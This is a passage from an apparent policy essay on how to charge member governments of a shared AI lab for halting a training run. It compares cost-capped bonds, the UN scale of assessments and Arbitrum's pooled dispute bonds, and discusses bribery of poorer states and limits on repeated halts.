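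Critics also say the caps attract hopeless claims. In 2025, a government-commissioned task force on nuclear regulation recommended doubling the caps at each stage of a case and removing protection from claimants who misuse the courts, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026). The government has accepted the proposal to adjust the caps, and changes are due by the end of 2027. In *Aarhus Convention* (2026), the justice minister, Sackman, blamed "a small number of unmeritorious legal challenges" for delaying nuclear plants and other projects. The Environmental Law Foundation, however, has warned that high costs may explain a fall in environmental challenges.

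A fixed cap is attractive mainly because a government would know before it acted the most it could lose. But a single low cap does not account for unequal wealth. If no member could owe more than $1 million, the United States could halt the lab for what its federal government spends in about five seconds. Even the English caps can be too high for some people, as a barrister pointed out in New Law Journal's *UK fails Aarhus compliance test* (2014).

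### The United Nations scale

Governments have already agreed on a way to divide costs by what each can afford. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets every country's share of the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027. The formula starts with national income, averaged over three-year and six-year periods, and reduces the shares of countries with heavy debts or low income per person. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. Other treaty bodies use the scale too, including the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025).

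The table applies UN shares to the 14-day halt of 100,000 chips, which costs $100.8 million at $3 per chip-hour if the lab reuses none of the chips. The halting member pays its share of that sum.

| Halting member | UN share | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $22.2 million |
| China | 20.004% | $20.2 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $7.0 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $5.7 million |
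| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $4.0 million |
| New Zealand | 0.302% | $304,000 |
| Ethiopia | 0.010% | $10,080 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | $1,008 |

The UN uses these percentages to divide a bill that all its members pay, but here only the member that halts the lab pays, so the others bear most of the loss. If New Zealand owned 2% of the lab and halted it, the others would lose $98.8 million and get back $304,000. That would be poor compensation, but this matters less if the charge only has to make a government think before it acts.

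The nine founders in MacAskill's plan have a combined UN share of about 47%. Rescaling their shares to add up to 100% would roughly double every charge, to $47 million for the United States and $646,000 for New Zealand. The ratio between the two charges would stay at about 73 to 1.

The UN scale of assessments would be easy to adopt because countries already accept it and the UN revises it every three years. A government would also find it hard to manipulate during a crisis, since the figures come from past national accounts. But the 22% ceiling limits the richest country's charge, and the floor produces charges too small to deter anyone.

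### Bonds that several parties share

Letting small members pool their money would also help them. The closest working example is on Arbitrum One, a cryptocurrency network that processes transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to Ethereum about once an hour. Ethereum can't verify these reports, so anyone has about a week to dispute one. A dispute can delay every user's withdrawals by roughly another week. BoLD, the protocol that settles these disputes, went live on February 12, 2025.

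A participant has to stake 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to post a report or to back a rival one in a dispute. Contesting the details takes further stakes of 555 and 79 ETH. Participants who backed the correct result get everything back, and those who backed a false one lose their whole stake.

Arbitrum says it based the size of its main bond on the cost of delay. In October 2024 users had about $3.4 billion on the network. If they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million. The bond of 3,600 ETH was worth nearly three times as much, about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum was then using. By the time *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) examined the protocol, the assets at stake had grown to about $10 billion, so a week's delay would cost $9.6 million at the same 5%. A bond that once looked generous can quickly become too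 small to cover the cost of delay, which is another reason for the lab to link its charge to the number of idle chips.

Few people can stake $9 million, so Arbitrum lets them pool their money. According to its *BoLD FAQ*, anyone can start a pool by naming the result they believe is correct. Others check that result on their own computers and contribute if they agree. They have about 6.4 days to raise enough money. Once they do, anyone can use the pool to open the dispute, and contributors can withdraw their money if they win. The software can't yet form pools automatically on the network, and Arbitrum concedes that the large bonds may exclude small participants who don't have a pool.

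The contributors don't need to trust each other because each can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Governments can't check a safety alarm this way. Two competent teams might study the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous, so a government that joined a pool would be risking its money on a judgment. Six days would also be far too long to wait.

A shared lab could reverse the order, letting one member halt the run at once and others join within, say, three days to share the charge. English courts give joint claimants no discount, since each has its own cap. Under that approach, New Zealand, Australia and Canada would together owe $4.9 million for the example halt. The treaty could instead charge the group only what its richest member would owe alone, here Canada's $2.6 million, and split that in proportion to their UN shares. New Zealand's part would fall from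 $304,000 to about $158,000.

This would reward a government for persuading others that its alarm was serious. But allies might join as a favour without looking at the evidence, so each should have to submit its own written reasons. A member should also keep the right to halt the lab alone, in case only it has noticed the danger.

### A common fund and interest

Arbitrum's users also provide a bond collectively. The network's governing body, whose members vote on how to spend its treasury, gave the Arbitrum Foundation money to stake. The foundation still loses the stake if it backs a false report, but the money belongs to the community, according to the foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD*. If the governing body withdraws the stake, the money can go only to the treasury, so the foundation can't divert it.

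A lab fund could similarly put up the deposit for a poor member. The member would then be risking the fund's money instead of its own, so the treaty could require the member to repay its UN share of the cost if the halt was not upheld. The other members should not be able to withdraw the fund's backing during a halt, or they could punish a small country for raising an alarm they disliked.

Members that put up their own money lose the use of it even if the review body upholds the halt. Arbitrum's governing body planned to compensate honest participants for this loss at about 3% to 4% a year, which at the lower rate would cost at most 108 ETH a year. At 4%, locking up $22.2 million for 14 days would cost the United States about $34,000 in lost interest. Keeping the same amount on deposit permanently would cost it $887,000 a year, so interest matters much more if members pay the deposit when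 they join.

Larger payments can backfire. Arbitrum gives winners only a 1% bounty from forfeited stakes, because otherwise an attacker could stake money on both sides and recover part of its own loss. A lab could create the same problem by accident if it distributed forfeited money according to equity. If the United States forfeited $22.2 million, it would get 52% back and pay only $10.6 million. Forfeited money should therefore go only to the other members. The same risk supports keeping any reward for upheld halts modest.

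### Acting through a poorer state

Because Tuvalu's charge is only $1,008, a rich government that wanted to obstruct the lab could offer to reimburse Tuvalu and give it $5 million in aid in return for calling the halt. If the rich government would have owed $22.2 million for calling the halt itself, it would save about $17 million.

A large shareholder would still lose through its own stake, whoever called the halt. The United States, for example, would lose $52.4 million in idle compute. The more likely sponsor of a halt is a rich country outside the lab that has a competing AI programme. It would lose nothing from the delay, and it has no right to halt the lab itself.

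Scaling the charge to income protects poor members that halt for safety, but it also makes them easier to bribe. The earlier model of the decision to halt left this out because it assumed that the benefit of a halt did not depend on the member's wealth. That is reasonable when the benefit is safety or prestige, but not when it is money. A dollar matters more to a poor government than to a rich one, whether it is gained or lost, so if the poor government's charge is cut to match its income, a smaller bribe is enough to persuade it to halt.

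A minimum charge, the most obvious solution, does not work well. If the sponsor expects to gain $15 million, a $1 million minimum would hardly discourage it, since the sponsor would pay the charge. To make the halt unprofitable, the minimum would have to be close to $15 million, and an honest poor member would then owe the same amount with no sponsor to pay it. Even with a $1 million minimum, Tuvalu would owe about as much as Switzerland does under the scale.

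Making members disclose their sponsors is more promising. English courts must take account of any financial support a claimant has received or is likely to receive when they vary a cap or consider an undertaking. The nuclear task force would go further and set the cap for a crowdfunded claimant at 70% of the money raised. A lab could charge for a sponsored halt at the richest backer's rate, so a halt that the United States paid Tuvalu to call would cost $22.2 million.

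But governments have many ways to hide such a payment. The sponsor could forgive a debt, support Tuvalu in an unrelated vote or promise aid for the following year. If the sponsor were outside the lab, the treaty could not bind it, and the members could pursue only Tuvalu. The rule would work better if the treaty counted hiding a sponsor among the false statements that prove bad faith.

The remaining option is to limit repeated halts, but a limit on each member would be easy to avoid. Twenty-eight countries pay the UN's minimum rate. If they all belonged to the lab, a sponsor could have each of them in turn call one 14-day halt, stopping the work for 392 days. The members would be charged a total of $28,224, while the idle compute would cost $2.8 billion.

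Charging more for each successive halt helps only if the treaty counts halts across the whole lab. Arbitrum's *Fraud Proof Protocols* describes a scheme where the second claim needs twice the basic bond, the third needs three times, and so on. Under that rule the 28 halts would cost $409,000, which is still trivial. If the charge doubled each time, it would pass $22.2 million at the sixteenth halt, but the country that called that halt might be honest and unable to pay.

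It would be better to limit halts that rely on the same evidence. Once the review body had rejected an alarm, another member could halt the run again only with new evidence. The UK government has proposed a similar limit on repeated unsuccessful challenges to major building projects. The lab could also copy how BoLD handles simultaneous disputes. BoLD runs them in parallel, so an attacker that opens ten causes no more delay than an attacker that opens one. If several members raised alarms about one run, the review body could hear them together under a single deadline. A sponsor could still invent new evidence for each halt, but it would have to deceive the review body each time.

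### Four rules compared

The table shows what the United States and New Zealand would pay for the $100.8 million halt if the review body did not uphold it. The flat bond is an invented figure of $10 million, and the scaled bond uses the UN shares. A member that abuses the power to halt compensates the others for their whole loss, on the view that a dishonest government deserves no discount for being poor. Each member also bears its own share of the cost of idle compute, about $52.4 million for the United States and $2 million for New Zealand.

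| Rule | US, sincere | US, obstructive | New Zealand, sincere | New Zealand, obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Flat bond | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Scaled bond | $22.2m | $22.2m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Charge for abuse only | $0 | $48.4m if proved | $0 | $98.8m if proved |

Suppose a government expects to win $50 million in concessions from an obstructive halt, even though it is certain to lose the review. The United States would not halt the lab under any of the rules, because its own share of the idle compute would cost it more than $50 million. New Zealand would go ahead with no charge, with the flat bond and with the scaled bond, under which its total cost would be only $2.3 million. The scaled bond thus adds most to the largest member's cost, even though that member's equity already restrains it.

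The charge for abuse could deter New Zealand only if the review body proved bad faith in at least 49% of such cases. In the earlier example of 100 halts, it did so in half, which would be barely enough.

A charge that large also puts honest members at risk. If the review body wrongly found bad faith in 5% of sincere halts that it did not uphold, New Zealand would lose $4.9 million on average, about 16 times its scaled bond. It would be better off with the scaled bond unless the review body made this mistake in fewer than about three in a thousand of those halts. The treaty could reduce this risk by capping the abuse charge for small members, but a cap below about $48 million would let the obstructive halt in this example pay off even if the review body proved bad faith every time.
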